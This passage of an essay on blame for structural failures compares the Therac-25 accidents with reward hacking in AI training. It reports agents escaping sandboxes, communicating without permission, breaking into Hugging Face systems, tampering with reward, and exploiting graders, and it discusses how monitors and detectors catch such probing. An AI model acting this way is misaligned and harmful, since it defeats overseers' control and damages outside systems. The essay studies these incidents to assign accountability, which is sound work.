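The older Therac-20 had the same flaw as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the flaw only blew fuses, because independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for that protection. In February 1987 AECL announced a circuit that would cut off the beam after one dangerous pulse, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it appeared had not made the machine safe.

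The sociologist Charles Perrow offered one explanation for accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some systems, small failures combine in ways nobody expected, and events move too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them likely sooner or later, however careful its operators are. The Therac-25 fits this description because parts of its program ran at the same time and changed the same data, and it delivered the dose in under a second. But the Therac-20 had the same flaw and a simple safeguard that worked, so AECL could have avoided the deaths in Tyler by choosing a different design.

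James Reason, who recommended Johnston's substitution test, distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are errors by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers leave in it, sometimes for years, until an error exposes them. In Tyler, the active failure occurred when the operator saw the message "Malfunction 54" and pressed the key to proceed, which delivered a second dose. The latent conditions included a machine that often paused for harmless reasons, hospital documentation that did not explain the message, an unplugged video monitor in the treatment room, and a broken intercom. The hospital could have fixed the monitor and the intercom, but only AECL could have restored the missing circuits.

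With so many contributors, it may be impossible to find one person responsible for the whole outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to the Therac-25. The programmer had not decided to do without the circuits, and the physicist in Tyler did not know about Hamilton. But several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, so finding another contributor does not reduce anyone's blame. Unlike the others, AECL received reports from different hospitals. By March 1986 it knew about the injuries in Hamilton and Yakima, so it had more reason than any single hospital to suspect the machine.

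### Every patch is also a warning

A designer who has patched one exploit knows that exploits of that kind are possible. The tenth exploit that works by altering the grader is therefore more foreseeable than the first, even if its details are new.

An invented example shows how quickly the warnings can add up. Suppose a designer doesn't know whether a verifier's architecture is sound. If it is, a new exploit of a certain kind appears in any month with probability 0.1. If it is flawed, the probability is 0.8, however many patches the designer adds. At first the designer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is flawed. An exploit in the first month raises this to

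(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

Each exploit spoils 50 hours of work, and rebuilding the verifier on a sound architecture would take 300 hours. The table's last column gives the hours of spoiled work that rebuilding would prevent over the next 12 months.

| Months so far, each with an exploit | Chance that the architecture is flawed | Chance of an exploit next month | Hours saved by rebuilding |
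|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 17% | 42 |
| 1 | 47% | 43% | 198 |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 368 |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 413 |

Rebuilding the verifier would not be worth the effort before any exploit appears or after the first one, but it is after the second. A designer who writes another one-line patch at that point fails to take a reasonable precaution. The engineer who wrote the original verifier had no such warning, so finding a structural problem can be a reason to excuse that engineer and to fault whoever decided to keep the architecture.

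Earlier patches warn of a structural problem only if they fixed the same kind of flaw. Similarly, when a plaintiff uses earlier accidents to show that a defendant knew of a danger, American courts require those accidents to resemble the one in the case. Ten patches for unrelated flaws give little warning of an eleventh flaw, although they may suggest that nobody is checking the work.

Even a clear warning does not always oblige a designer to rebuild. Designers often find flaws by trial because that takes the least effort, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list planned revision as one reason rewards are incomplete. If each exploit in the example spoiled 5 hours of work instead of 50, rebuilding would save only 42 hours over the year, even if the designer were certain the architecture was flawed. Patching every month would then be sensible, and nobody would be at fault for the tenth exploit,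 even though it was foreseeable.

That defence works as long as failures do little harm and stay contained, but training can make an exploit more harmful than it looks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that its staff or monitors had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree in the simulated attacks. An exploit that spoils five hours of work on one task may therefore affect what the agent does on other tasks. An ordinary training run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones, so a few unpatched exploits would probably do less damage than these 80 environments did.

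### A patch that lasted about a day

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in cybersecurity evaluations got around limits meant to keep them separate and offline. OpenAI patched the weaknesses it had found and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July 2026, the agents had found another way around the limits, and a few days later they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

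*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, reports that the first runs in its data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July and that agents were communicating without permission again by 17:00 the next day.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI restarted after the patch. Rogero writes that the company "proceeded with training", while OpenAI mentions evaluations and Wijk and colleagues mention experiments. Whatever it restarted, the patch could not remove what the model had already learned from the earlier weaknesses. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the activity had trained while those weaknesses were open. During one of its training runs, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and some earned a reward.

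The new route used a vulnerability that nobody had known about, so OpenAI could not have patched it in advance. But the company did have warnings of the same general kind of failure. An internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the evaluations, and the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that a service the agents shared had been under unauthorised control. From then on, OpenAI could not reasonably assume that failures in these evaluations would stay contained.

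OpenAI also had a precaution available. It already used software to monitor agents' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. Similarly, in *The T. J. Hooper*, other tugs already had working radios. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the July versions might have done worse.

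OpenAI published two documents on 26 August that describe the early warnings differently. The technical report says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says that they "should have", which comes close to admitting fault.

All three meanings of "structural" apply to this case. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, so any exploit that seems likely to earn a reward is worth trying. The architecture also had supposedly separate agents share a service. The organisation had a problem too, because the leaders who handled the July response did not understand the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

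OpenAI has since paused some training, isolated its agents more strictly, and set clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A rule like that might have changed the decision of 27 June, whereas patching the evaluation would not have.

### Anthropic's freeze and pause

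Anthropic describes an organisational problem. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and exploits and faulty settings were accumulating faster than staff could remove them. In April it froze all changes to the environments used in its main training runs, and the freeze lasted about a month. It wrote a common specification for rewards and environments and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments, and it brought them back only after repairs.

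The freeze stopped the supply of new environments, which is a decision for managers and not for the author of any one environment.

In a separate pause, after disclosing on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during evaluations, Anthropic stopped using higher-risk training environments with unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause it built a program that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment, and adjusted the program so that training would not teach the model to avoid detection. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the detector.

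These measures did not remove every flaw. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. In a later assessment, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour as serious as that in the incidents.

The argument from notice also applies to Anthropic. The company noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, tended to exploit rewards, and it built tools to catch such exploits from then on. It therefore knew about the general problem for more than a year before the freeze. During that time it improved its checks with each new model, which counts in its favour, but it also increased production of environments beyond what those checks could handle.

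### Can "structural" excuse everyone?

A structural diagnosis leaves nobody to answer for the harm if the engineer can shift blame to the architecture, the manager to the deadline, and the company to its competitors.

To avoid this, a critic should say who could have changed the structure, what warning they had and what the change would have required. For the Therac-25, the critic would ask who at AECL decided to rely on software and who kept to that decision after the injuries in Hamilton and Yakima. If nobody had both the warning and the power to act, the critic should ask who set up the organisation so that warnings did not reach the people who could act.

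Courts have sometimes refused to let a company benefit from such a division. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court held that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it. That was a criminal case about reporting cash transactions, and other courts have been reluctant to extend its reasoning, but it still suggests a sensible way to judge an AI developer. If one team sees an exploit in May and another restarts the agents in July, the organisation had been warned before the restart, whether or not the second team knew about the exploit.

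Competition is a more serious excuse, because a company that stops to rebuild may lose ground to one that doesn't. Anthropic says it wants the industry to agree on a way to slow down together, partly to prevent a "race to the bottom". But OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training without waiting for such an agreement, so the precaution was possible despite competition, though expensive. On the economic reading of the Hand formula, part of that expense should not count, because some of the business one developer loses goes to another and is not a loss to society.

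A structural diagnosis doesn't always excuse the engineer either. Someone who writes the fourth patch for the same kind of exploit has had as much warning as anyone. They may not have the authority to replace the verifier, but they can tell the person who does, which takes about as long as writing the patch.
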